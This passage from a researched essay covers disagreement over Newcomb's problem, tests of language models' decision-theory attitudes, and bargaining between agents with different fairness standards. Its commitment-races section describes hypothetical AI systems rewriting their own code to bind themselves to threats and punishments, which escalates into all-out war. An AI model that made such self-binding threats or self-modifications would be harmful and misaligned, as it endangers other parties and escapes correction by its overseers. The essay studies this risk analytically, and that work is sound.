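The last row covers a broader group and leaves out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, so its figures can't be compared with those from 2009. The row adds up to slightly more than 100% because people could choose more than one answer. Opinion hardly changed in comparable departments over eleven years. Among the philosophers who answered both times, support for one-boxing went from 23.1% to 21.7% and support for two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%.

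Decision theorists agree with each other more than other philosophers do. Of those who chose a side in the 2020 survey, 22.7% favoured one box, compared with 46.1% of other philosophers. This could mean that expertise leads people to the right answer, that students who find two-boxing convincing are more likely to become decision theorists, or that students pick up the view from their teachers. We can't tell from the survey which of these explanations are right.

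Outside the profession, opinion on Newcomb's problem is close to even. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post about the views of AI models, reports that Caspar Oesterheld compared many polls and found that the larger ones tend towards an equal split, with one-boxing slightly ahead. Nozick noticed that his friends and students also divided about evenly, though almost all of them found the answer obvious.

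### Opinion among AI models

AI language models are a second group of reasoners, and researchers have begun to test how well they understand these problems and which answers they favour. In 2024, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and three colleagues published a dataset of questions for this purpose. PromptLayer's *Can AI Truly Grasp Decision-Making?* (2024) summarises their work. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports their main finding, that models with better general abilities and a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to one-box.

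The current version is called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and a second expert checked each one. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answer. Someone who guessed on the 407 would get 40% right.

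The best models have almost mastered the questions that have correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. These questions are about how to reason through cases with predictors and near-copies, so followers of CDT and EDT could both get full marks.

Models that score higher on the other part also tend to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's on the attitude questions. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models tested, but it is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. EDT and LDT give the same answer to nearly all the questions, so a preference for EDT's answers may be a preference for LDT. When experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly which theory they preferred, both chose FDT in all 100 trials.

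Specialists therefore lean toward two-boxing, while capable models lean toward one-boxing. If expertise is evidence of the truth, their opinions support opposite conclusions.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* includes a small test of how firm models' answers are. Seven leading models from early 2026 all took one box in the standard problem. The experimenter then reduced the larger prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box then yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so EDT and FDT, like CDT, favour taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi changed their answers, one model declined to give a personal view, and the other four still took one box. EDT and FDT would support that choice with a predictor who is right more than 99.95% of the time. But Grok calculated the values as $990 and $1,010 and still took one box,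 which fits none of the three theories. The experimenter describes the test as exploratory because it used only a few prompts.

The wording of a prompt can also change the answer. Another user found that Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Its default answer may have reflected what it had read about philosophers' opinions.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

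Agreement is strong evidence when reasoners reach it independently. Suppose a reasoner has a 60% chance of endorsing one-boxing if one-boxing is correct and a 40% chance if it isn't. If seven independent reasoners endorse it, the odds that it is correct go up by a factor of 1.5⁷, or about 17. Someone who began at 50% should then be about 94% confident. But if all seven copied their answer from one such reasoner, they provide only as much evidence as that reasoner, and the same person should be only 60% confident.

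Language models are probably closer to the second case. Developers train them on much of the same text, and many people who write about Newcomb's problem online favour one-boxing. Some developers also train their models on the output of other companies' models. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* lists other possible explanations, including that human raters prefer cooperative-sounding answers and that one-boxing is correct. The agreement alone doesn't show which of these explains it.

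Models also agree on other questions that divide philosophers. Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take* describes how David Freeborn, a philosopher at its London campus, gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey and found that they often agreed where philosophers don't. In another experiment, seven models tried to predict the opinions of 277 individual philosophers. The predicted views were much more uniform than the philosophers' actual views, partly because the models predicted too much agreement among specialists in the same field. Models are unlikely to have found the truth on all of these questions, so their training probably produces much of the agreement.

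The link between ability and one-boxing is somewhat better evidence, because better reasoners might be more likely to find a correct answer. The link doesn't seem to arise only because weaker models misunderstand the cases, since general ability still predicted a model's attitude after the researchers took into account how well it understood the particular case. But newer models are both more capable and trained differently, and for Anthropic's main models, release date predicts attitudes as well as ability does.

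An experiment on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 shows that training can change these attitudes. The experimenters had the model play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself, in which a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. They compared each answer with other answers from the same batch. If a fraction c of the batch cooperates, a cooperator averages about 2c − 1 points and a defector about 2c. Defectors always score about one point more, so the training reinforced defection, even though each player gets one point when the whole batch cooperates and nothing when it defects.

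After 70 rounds of this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory, even in abstract discussion. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from EDT's to CDT's, and two changed the other way. The arguments for and against CDT had not changed. Two models may therefore agree about Newcomb's problem only because their developers trained them similarly. Knowing about that shared training could still help a bargainer predict the other side's claim.

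## Why agents who share a theory may still make incompatible demands

Suppose one decision theory is correct, and A and B have both found it and know that they have. They no longer disagree about what makes a choice rational, including in Newcomb's problem. But their claims of 6.25 and 5 still add up to more than ten. Whether they avoid a breakdown depends on how much of a bargainer's behaviour a decision theory determines.

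### The mirroring argument

Some people who write about advanced AI think a shared decision theory would be enough to prevent incompatible demands. They expect sufficiently capable agents to all discover the correct theory and follow it. Two such agents would think alike, so each could treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. If one demanded too much, the other would too, and both would get nothing, so each would make a fair demand. DiGiovanni, who doubts this argument, described it in 2025 as a hope that mature superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) will cooperate because their decisions are correlated.

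Harsanyi's uniqueness argument was about what rational players should expect of each other. The mirroring argument relies instead on a link between their choices, like the one in the twin prisoner's dilemma. CDT gives that link no weight when neither choice causes the other, so the argument works only if the correct theory is EDT or a version of LDT. We will assume it is LDT.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that two agents can share a theory without sharing a decision procedure. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he points out that agents who treat the same theory as an ideal may still model a problem differently, notice different evidence about the other side, and use different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too long. For example, if A sees the division of ten units as a single deal, while B sees it as the first of many and wants a reputation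 for firmness, both could apply LDT without error and get different answers.

A defender could reply that the agents don't have to be alike in every respect, since Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators may have different circuits and still return the same answer to the same sum. But the calculators agree because they receive the same numbers, whereas A and B work from different ones. A's claim depends on how likely it thinks B is to give way, and B's claim depends on a different probability, which B estimated from its own experience.

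Followers of one theory may also disagree about what they are choosing. In DiGiovanni's example, followers of EDT consider cooperating with distant agents they will never meet. "Deciding to cooperate" could mean committing to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment, or just doing something cooperative now. These two acts may be evidence about different groups of agents.

Capable agents may settle on different procedures because the best one depends on the opponents, as it did in the tournaments. If A learned to bargain among timid agents and B among stubborn ones, each may have learned the most effective procedure for its surroundings. DiGiovanni thinks this would weaken the link between their decisions. He adds that agents may have to make important deals long before they are capable enough to converge on anything.

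### Insisting and conceding

We can treat the dispute as a game in which each agent either insists on its own standard or concedes to the other's. A claims 6.25 if it insists and 5 if it concedes, while B claims 5 if it insists and 3.75 if it concedes. In each pair below, A's payoff comes first:

| | B insists | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | (0, 0) | (6.25, 3.75) |
| A concedes | (5, 5) | (5, 3.75) |

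This has the structure of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each agent does better by insisting if the other concedes, and by conceding if the other insists. When both concede, neither claims the last 1.25 units.

A faces the same gamble as before, so it should insist only if q, the probability that B will concede, is above 0.8. If p is the probability that A will concede, B should insist when 5p > 3.75, or p > 0.75. For an agent that follows EDT or LDT, these probabilities must account for any link between the two choices.

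Suppose the agents see no such link. Most of A's past opponents gave way, so it puts q at 0.9. B's experience has been similar, so it puts p at 0.85. Insisting is worth 5.625 to A and 4.25 to B, so both insist and both get nothing. Neither has miscalculated or departed from the correct theory. Their estimates needn't have been careless either, since someone who is 90% confident should expect to be wrong one time in ten.

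DiGiovanni explains such cases by distinguishing what is best ex ante, given what an agent knows when it chooses, from what turns out best ex post. Insisting on its demand can be the better gamble for each agent ex ante, even though both gambles may fail together and cause a breakdown. People often infer that very intelligent agents would avoid a breakdown because it is worse for both ex post than some deal would have been, but this doesn't follow if insisting was the better choice for each ex ante.

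Requiring A and B to play a Nash equilibrium would not determine who should give way. In one equilibrium only A insists, in another only B does, and in a third A insists with probability 25% and B with probability 20%. In the third, negotiations break down 5% of the time, and on average A gets 5 and B gets 3.75, the same as if both always conceded.

A common prior would help more. Suppose A and B share a prior that covers what each will later learn and do, and their rationality is common knowledge. When A insists, B must concede at least four times as often as it insists, because otherwise insisting would not be worthwhile for A. When B insists, A must likewise concede at least three times as often as it insists. For every clash there are at least four cases in which only A insists and at least three in which only B does, so clashes make up at most one case in eight. But the correct decision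 theory doesn't provide A and B with a common prior, and Sugden's objections to assuming one still apply.

### Two agents who must choose alike

If A thinks that B may mirror its choice, insisting becomes riskier. Let c be the probability that B's choice will copy A's, and suppose that B otherwise concedes with probability 0.9. If A insists, the chance that B concedes is 0.9(1 − c), which is above 0.8 only if c is below about 11%. For B, whose figure is 0.85, the limit is about 12%. Even a fairly weak link is therefore enough to make both agents concede, which counts in favour of the mirroring argument.

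An agent that can break the link between its choice and the other's has a reason to do so if it is confident enough that the other will give way. If A realises that B is worried about mirroring and will concede unless it copies A, then A should insist whenever c is below 20%. A would gain by making its choice less like B's, perhaps by basing it on some detail of its own history. DiGiovanni makes this point against the idea that capable agents will all settle on one simple method.

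Suppose, though, that the agents are certain to choose alike. If they are choosing between insisting and conceding, they get (0, 0), a breakdown, if both insist and (5, 3.75) if both concede. Both prefer the second outcome, so they concede and waste 1.25 units. This outcome isn't Pareto-optimal, and neither bargaining solution recommends it.

They could instead describe the choice as one between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. They would then get (5, 5) if both chose Nash and (6.25, 3.75) if both chose Kalai-Smorodinsky. Neither outcome wastes anything, but B prefers the first and A prefers the second. A procedure that favors whoever runs it would return "Kalai-Smorodinsky" for A and "Nash" for B, so their choices would no longer match.

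The first description matches A's standing firm with B's standing firm, while the second matches it with B's giving way. The twin prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because the players' positions are interchangeable, so it is obvious which of their acts correspond. A and B are in different positions, so their shared theory would also have to tell them what counts as making the same choice.

Averaging the payoffs, as someone might who had an even chance of being A or B, wouldn't decide between the two solutions, because both average 5. It would only give a reason to avoid waste. Averaging also isn't scale invariant. If we doubled all of A's figures, the procedure would select the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

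An agent that doesn't know whether it will be powerful or weak doesn't always have reason to be moderate. It could decide to make aggressive demands whenever it is powerful, if it would gain enough then to outweigh its losses when it is weak.

### Commitment races

A and B have so far chosen without seeing each other's claims. If A could commit to claiming 6.25 and show B that it had done so, B's best response would be to take 3.75. If B committed to claiming 5 first, A's best response would be to take 5. Each agent therefore gets 1.25 units more if it commits first than if the other does.

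Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can lead agents to commit as early as they can, before they know enough to commit wisely. His argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They will give in to a credible threat, even an outrageous one, if resisting would be worse, and they will make threats when they expect others to give in without retaliating. Reputation often restrains them, but Kokotajlo thinks it won't always be enough when the stakes are high.

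The race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it decides, rather than on clock time. If B works out that A will claim 6.25 and plans around this, A has in effect moved first, even if B announces its claim a week earlier. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position. The two agents would do better if both learned more before committing, but each would rather stop learning a little sooner than the other.

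*The Commitment Races problem* describes a case very close to the dispute between A and B. Two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

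In the ten-unit problem, A's standard gives 6.25 to A and 3.75 to B, while B's standard gives each of them 5. When each claims the share its own standard gives it, the other sees the claim as bullying, though both meant only to defend themselves. They could have followed the same decision theory throughout, since it might have recommended a defensive commitment to each. If they refuse a deal and also carry out costly punishments, both may end up with less than the zero they would get at the disagreement point.

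Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a crude commitment, one that doesn't allow for other reasonable ideas of fairness, because it is under pressure to commit before it has thought of improvements like this. Its designers might see the flaw at once while the agent misses it, because it committed when it was less wise in the relevant respects. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought about how to prevent disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the most likely outcome.

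Another objection is that people rarely get into fights of this kind. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and fortunately she couldn't make the threat binding. A program could bind itself by changing its own code, and it might be able to prove to others that it had. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

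A commitment is also useless if the other side never learns of it. In Chicken, a driver can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but not if the other is blindfolded. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw away the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the driver will then act on prior beliefs whatever the other does. If A and B both refuse to look, they are back in the simultaneous game, where they get nothing with estimates of 0.9 and 0.85.

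### Why updatelessness does not end the race

An updateless agent might seem to gain nothing by rushing into a commitment. It can wait until it meets an opponent, work out what it would have been good to commit to, and then act as though it had made that commitment long ago.

Some researchers propose open-minded updatelessness, a flexible version of updatelessness in which an agent can revise its plan when it thinks of possibilities its earlier self hadn't considered. This helps with commitments that an agent makes because it has overlooked something. In an example from DiGiovanni, Alice worries about conflict with Bob and commits to accept any offer above 20%. She hasn't heard of Yudkowsky's policy for unfair offers, which she would have preferred and which would have given her more bargaining power. If she were open-minded, she could adopt that policy once she learned of it.

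A and B, however, already know about both bargaining solutions. An updateless agent avoids letting its claim depend on information if, judging from its prior, it expects to lose more than it gains by doing so. The most obvious example of such information is the other side's claim. If A and B both ignore each other's claims for this reason, DiGiovanni notes, they are playing simultaneous Chicken again. Each will insist if, based on its prior, it thinks the other is likely enough to concede, and their priors may differ.

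In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) draws partly on joint work with Abram Demski to describe the difficulty as a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. Suppose A plans to insist unless it finds that B is insisting. This plan prevents a breakdown, but if B knows about it, B will insist and A will get 5. If A plans to insist no matter what, it will get 6.25 from a B who adapts and nothing from a B who doesn't. The better plan depends on which kind of opponent B is, but if A investigates before choosing, B may be able to exploit how A responds to what it finds.

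Soto thinks A would face the same problem if it learned everything first and decided afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on what A has learned about B, then B can influence it. Otherwise, A made the decision from its prior, so A was updateless from the start.

The same trade-off applies to mathematical facts. In Soto's version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor checks whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even instead of flipping a coin. An agent that doesn't know the digit would plan to pay, but one that works it out and updates on it may find that paying can only lose it money. Yet the digit might be useful elsewhere, so the agent has reason not to ignore it everywhere. Agents face a similar choice about results in game theory, which may help them predict what an opponent is likely to do.

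Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear learning, because it can take in any information and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said his argument had never required the agent to stay ignorant. The agent still has to decide, from its prior, which information may change its action. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, so their plans may clash.

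One reader of Soto's essay suggested a simple rule that agents should update on calculations but not on observations. Agents would then have no reason to avoid thinking, and would not race to stop thinking early. Soto replied that some agents might expect to gain by ignoring certain calculations, and that the others could not count on them to follow the rule. He also considered the answer that everyone should use the correct decision theory to find the nicest equilibrium, but called it question-begging because agents may disagree about which equilibrium is nicest. For example, A and B agree on the theory, but A thinks the fair outcome is (6.25, 3.75) and B thinks it is (5, 5).

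Soto leaves open whether an agent that bets everything on its prior would last longer than one that always adapts. The first may win a great deal when its prior is right but suffer ruinous conflicts when it is wrong, while the second avoids conflict but may lose most of its resources to opponents who exploit it. DiGiovanni notes that updateless agents also need others to believe they are updateless. Because ordinary updating works well in most situations, an opponent may suspect that an agent who claims to ignore a threat will give in when it comes.

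### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who act, in some sense, like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. Committing first helps an agent only because the other side rewards it. If an agent's response to an unfair demand leaves the demander no better off than a fair demand would, nobody has a reason to race against that agent. He proposed a specific rule for responding this way in simple games and expects the correct reasoning to extend to all of them.

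He also says that he invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly sane agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommends being similarly suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9 out of $10. It seems especially odd that the agent who thinks less should win.

This is a strong reply when the agents agree on what is fair. When they don't, both can follow Yudkowsky's advice and still make incompatible demands. A can adopt a policy under which B gains nothing by claiming more than 3.75, and B can adopt one under which A gains nothing by claiming more than 5. Each policy is meant to change the other agent's behaviour, but each agent keeps to its own policy to avoid being exploited, so neither changes its claim. A can say that B should have responded to the incentives A created, but B can say the same about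 A.

DiGiovanni makes a related criticism of the advice to commit to a fair demand and resist unfair ones. The advice works if nearly everyone else adopts compatible policies, or if opponents choose their policies in response to one's own. But an agent who follows it isn't choosing its policy in response to theirs, so it can't be sure that they will be any more accommodating. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more opponents will accept a fair one, but he thinks an agent with unusual values, or unusual confidence that others will yield, might reasonably risk making one.

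Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He also thought it plausible that agents would simply try to win these races as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. He concluded that commitment races are a fundamental challenge to decision theory, and that it would be a mistake to think we roughly know what agents should do and only have to get AI systems to do it.

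Yudkowsky replied that he agreed there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties that a solution would need, not claiming to have derived one from first principles. If this is right, we assume a lot by supposing that A and B already hold the correct theory. Either the theory leaves commitment races unsolved, or it includes an answer that nobody has yet worked out, and that answer would have to specify which claims A and B should hold to and how firmly.

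Kokotajlo agreed with Dai and suggested looking beyond simple decision theories. People have learned customs for getting along with others who have different ideas of fairness, and he thought many people might do better in such conflicts than any agent that strictly follows CDT, EDT or an updateless theory. An agent could also have a firm rule against being exploited. The more agents have such rules, the less anyone gains by bullying. DiGiovanni answered that a would-be exploiter could adopt an equally firm rule against compromise, for the same reason. Kokotajlo still expected advanced AI systems to handle these conflicts better than people do, but he was not confident enough to drop the problem from his main priorities.

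*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, is more optimistic. It argues that agents who never communicate and strike deals by simulating each other are under no real time pressure. Each agent has to settle on its commitment before it looks at the other's, and before its own thinking becomes too elaborate for the other to simulate. According to the argument, neither deadline is urgent, so each agent can think about bargaining for as long as it needs and choose a sensible demand before looking at the other's commitment.

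Races to commit seem hard to avoid in thought experiments because some of the agents are so simple that others know their ultimatum at once. The post compares these agents to rocks, which nobody can negotiate with. It argues that a real agent of this kind would either be too stupid to have much power or have been created by a more intelligent agent. In the second case, the others are really bargaining with the creator, and they can refuse to look at what it has made until they have committed too.

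Four days after publishing the post, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that became one before learning of the exception. Such rocks can't have been responding to the exception, so in the author's model it avoids some conflicts without making the agent worse off. But then agents who turn themselves into rocks without thinking about the exception will win, and the race may begin again. A commenter had argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become one. If bargainers often disguised themselves as rocks, others would grow suspicious and refuse all rocks. The author thought this might be a better reason for optimism than the original one, but was less certain that races would end fairly.

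The author kept a more modest proposal, which is to use graded penalties so that slightly incompatible commitments don't lead to disaster. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each will destroy whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x%, then

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. They lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

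If A and B use the same rule when both insist, their payoffs a and b satisfy

a = 5 − 0.5(5 − b) and b = 3.75 − 0.5(6.25 − a).

The solution is a = 3.75 and b = 2.5. This is much better for both agents than a breakdown, but it also makes insisting less risky. Suppose that, as the post recommends, they share whatever neither of them claims, so that if both concede they get 5.625 and 4.375. If a clash leaves them with nothing, A should insist only if it thinks B will concede with probability above about 0.89, and B should insist only if it thinks A will concede with probability above about 0.86. With graded penalties, both thresholds fall to about 0.67. If each puts the other's chance of conceding at 0.75, both concede under the threat of a complete breakdown and get 5.625 and 4.375, whereas under graded penalties both insist and get 3.75 and 2.5.

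## Procedures for bargainers who keep different standards

Graded penalties let A and B avoid a total breakdown while each keeps its own idea of fairness. Several other procedures also work without a correct decision theory or a shared bargaining solution, but they lead to different outcomes, and A and B have to accept something before they can use any of them.

### Capping each agent at its own claim

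Meta-bargaining takes the bargaining solutions the agents favour and returns one outcome. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the economist Eric van Damme with introducing it. His procedure, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), works as follows:

1. Each agent applies its favoured solution to the problem and claims the payoff it would get.
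2. The agents discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it has just claimed.
3. They apply their solutions to the outcomes that remain, make new claims, and repeat.

A names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B names the Nash solution. Their claims change like this:

| Round | Most A could get | Most B could get | A's claim | B's claim | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6.25 | 5 | 11.25 |
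| 2 | 6.25 | 5 | 5.56 | 5 | 10.56 |
| 3 | 5.56 | 5 | 5.26 | 5 | 10.26 |
| 4 | 5.26 | 5 | 5.13 | 5 | 10.13 |

If A's last claim was x, its next one is 10x/(x + 5). The part of A's claim above 5 shrinks by slightly more than half each time, so the outcome approaches (5, 5), which is the outcome B wanted.

The first cap lowers A's maximum payoff from 10 to 6.25 but B's only from 6 to 5, so A's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls. The Nash solution stays at (5, 5) because it satisfies contraction independence.

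If both agents named Kalai-Smorodinsky, they would settle at once on (6.25, 3.75), but B could then get 5 by switching to Nash. If both named Nash, A would gain nothing by switching to Kalai-Smorodinsky, since its claim would still fall towards 5. Van Damme proved more generally that, among the solutions he allowed, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem when the agents choose which solutions to name.

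The allowed solutions must satisfy four axioms. Three are the properties that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share. The fourth is risk sensitivity, which roughly means that an agent does no worse when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. In the tariff example, both solutions gave the European Union a better deal when the candidate country was more risk-averse.

Van Damme also showed that the Nash solution can be derived using a much weaker axiom, recursivity, in place of contraction independence, which A rejects. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies the other axioms and so must violate recursivity, which gives A a reason to reject recursivity too.

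A could also object to the procedure because it works by deleting outcomes, and A and B disagree about whether deleting outcomes should affect a fair division. The procedure gives an obvious advantage to a solution that ignores such deletions.

Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that the procedure can also waste part of the surplus, so its outcome is not always Pareto-optimal. Suppose B names Peitler's relative utilitarian rule. A and B first claim 6.25 and 6, then 5.10 and 6, then 4.60 and 4.90. The claims of 4.60 and 4.90 can both be met, so bargaining stops with about half a unit unclaimed. Naeve-Steinweg modified the procedure to add some desirable properties while keeping van Damme's conclusions.

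### Mechanisms that favour other solutions

Other mechanisms lead to different solutions. In the economist Youngsub Chun's version of van Damme's procedure, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that is an equilibrium in every problem. Chun's mechanism also fails to guarantee Pareto-optimal outcomes. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai--Smorodinsky solution* (2003) discusses his mechanism and proposes a modification that leads to the same solution but avoids some of the faults.

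*A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* changes Chun's mechanism in another way and gets a third winner, the egalitarian solution, which gives both agents the same gain over the disagreement point. In the ten-unit problem, both this and the Nash solution give (5, 5). But the egalitarian solution depends on the units used to measure each agent's gains. If we doubled all of B's figures, it would give A 6.67 units of the good and B 3.33, while the Nash solution would still give each agent 5.

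A single mechanism can even lead to different solutions depending on one of its settings. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) let players either revise their claims to reach a compromise or pursue them in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When each player's plan remains its best choice at every stage, the players reach the Nash solution if the rules allow no revisions and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if the rules allow all revisions. A and B would therefore have opposite preferences about whether to allow revisions.

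The simplest compromise is to average the two proposed splits, (6.25, 3.75) and (5, 5), which gives (5.625, 4.375). But averaging rewards exaggeration. If A proposed (10, 0) instead, the average would be (7.5, 2.5). *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) studies a step-by-step mechanism where each agent always does best to propose the solution that favours it most, called its dictatorial solution. When both do so, they reach the discrete Raiffa solution.

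The calculation of this solution for A and B starts at the disagreement point, (0, 0). A could get 10 with B at zero, and B could get 6 with A at zero. The midpoint between (10, 0) and (0, 6) is (5, 3). From there, A could get 7 with B still at 3, and B could get 5 with A still at 5. The midpoint between (7, 3) and (5, 5) is (6, 4), which uses all ten units. So even if both agents ask for everything, they end up with a moderate division, although closer to the one A favoured.

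Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, also improve the disagreement point in stages until it reaches the edge of the feasible set. A and B could apply this idea by starting from the least that either proposal gives each agent, which is 5 for A and 3.75 for B. This leaves 1.25 units to divide, and either agent could receive all of it. That smaller problem is symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both split it equally, giving (5.625, 4.375). A and B can therefore agree while keeping their standards, which differ only when a problem is asymmetric.

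A compromise between two standards can also produce the same outcome as a third. Marco-Gil and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on unanimous concessions and showed that it produces the Nash solution when the agents start from two opposite versions of egalitarianism.

The table compares some of these outcomes:

| Procedure | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's procedure, with A naming Kalai-Smorodinsky and B naming Nash | 5 | 5 |
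| Average of the two proposed splits | 5.625 | 4.375 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's step-by-step averaging | 6 | 4 |
| Chun's mechanism, if both name its winning solution | 6.25 | 3.75 |

A would prefer Chun's mechanism and B would prefer van Damme's, so they could end up arguing over the same 1.25 units again. This is the same general regress, but over mechanisms instead of theories. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel 2002) makes B's case somewhat stronger. Its procedure lets agents name any bargaining solution, works for any number of players, and still supports the Nash solution. A therefore can't blame the result on van Damme's restrictions, but it can still ask why it should use Trockel's procedure.

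Meta-bargaining is most useful to agents who care more about avoiding a breakdown than about which mechanism they use. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni is more interested in the problem that some agents may have an incentive to refuse all symmetric solutions than in finding more appealing ones.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

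Yudkowsky's rule for discouraging unfair demands doesn't need a mechanism that both sides agree on. An agent decides the largest demand it considers fair, accepts any demand up to that limit, and accepts larger ones with a probability just low enough that the other side can't expect to gain by asking for more.

Suppose A proposes (6.25, 3.75) and B thinks A should get only 5. If B accepts with probability p, A's expected payoff is 6.25p. B therefore sets p just below 5/6.25 = 0.8. A can then expect slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to propose (5, 5). B can expect about 0.8 × 3.75 = 3.

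In general, if A demands x, which is more than 5, B accepts with probability just below 5/x. The cost to B depends on the size of the disagreement:

| A's demand | B accepts with probability just below | A's expected payoff, just below | B's expected payoff, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 98% | 5 | 4.80 |
| 6.25 | 80% | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0 |

An agent who refused every unfair demand would get nothing even when the two sides disagreed by a tenth of a unit. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B would lose only about a fifth of a unit in that case. B also doesn't have to compare its own payoffs with A's, because the probability 5/6.25 depends only on A's payoffs and stays the same if we double them all.

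The rule gives an advantage to the agent who responds. If A cares only about its payoff and knows B's rule, it proposes (5, 5). But if B proposes and A applies the same rule by its own standard, A accepts a claim of 5 with probability just below 3.75/5, or 0.75, so B does better to claim 3.75. Each agent would therefore like the other to propose, and they need some way to decide who does.

If both propose what they consider fair anyway, they expect about (5, 3) when A proposes and about (3.75, 3.75) when B does. If a coin toss decides who proposes, the average is about (4.38, 3.38). They then lose an average of 2.25 of the ten units, which is much better than losing all of them.

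The rule requires B to randomise and A to believe that B will. Once A has proposed (6.25, 3.75), B gets 3.75 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so if B follows CDT and has made no commitment, it will accept. B therefore needs either a binding commitment or an updateless policy. The rule affects A's proposal only if A knows about the rule before making it.

### Stepping down through worse offers

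Yudkowsky's other procedure avoids random rejection. In his example, quoted in DiGiovanni's essay, an agent starts from the outcome it considers fair, say (100, 100), where the first number is its own payoff. It is also willing to accept (98, 99), then (96, 98), and so on. Each step lowers its own payoff by 2 and the other agent's by 1. The other agent prepares a similar list based on its own idea of fairness, and the two settle where their lists meet. If their ideas of fairness are too far apart, they may still fail to reach a deal.

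Suppose each step costs the agent who takes it ten times as much as it costs the other. A starts at (6.25, 3.75), and after giving up t units its offer is

(6.25 − t, 3.75 − 0.1t).

B starts at (5, 5), and after giving up s units its offer is

(5 − 0.1s, 5 − s).

The two offers match when t and s are both about 1.39. A then gets about 4.86 and B about 3.61, so they waste roughly 1.5 of the ten units. Neither has to accept the other's standard.

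The small loss that each concession imposes on the other side discourages exaggeration. If A started from (7.25, 2.75), the lists would meet at (4.75, 2.5), which is worse for both. If concessions didn't lower the other side's payoff, as in a variant DiGiovanni attributes to Stuart Armstrong, the lists would meet at (5, 3.75) and A would get 5 with either starting point, so exaggerating would neither help nor hurt it.

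A higher penalty gives a stronger incentive but also wastes more. If each step lowered the other side's payoff by half as much as it lowered the payoff of the agent who took it, the lists would meet at (3.75, 2.5), the same point as under the graded penalties described earlier. A and B therefore need penalties low enough for the lists to meet at a point better than a breakdown, but they don't have to agree on what would have been fair.

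*Cooperative Oracles* is a post that generalises Yudkowsky's idea to games with more players. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. In the example, B's fair set contains outcomes where A gets no more than B's list allows, given what B gets. A's fair set limits B's payoff in the same way. The best outcome that lies in both sets is again about (4.86, 3.61). Agents can use this approach even if they have different reasons for their fair sets.

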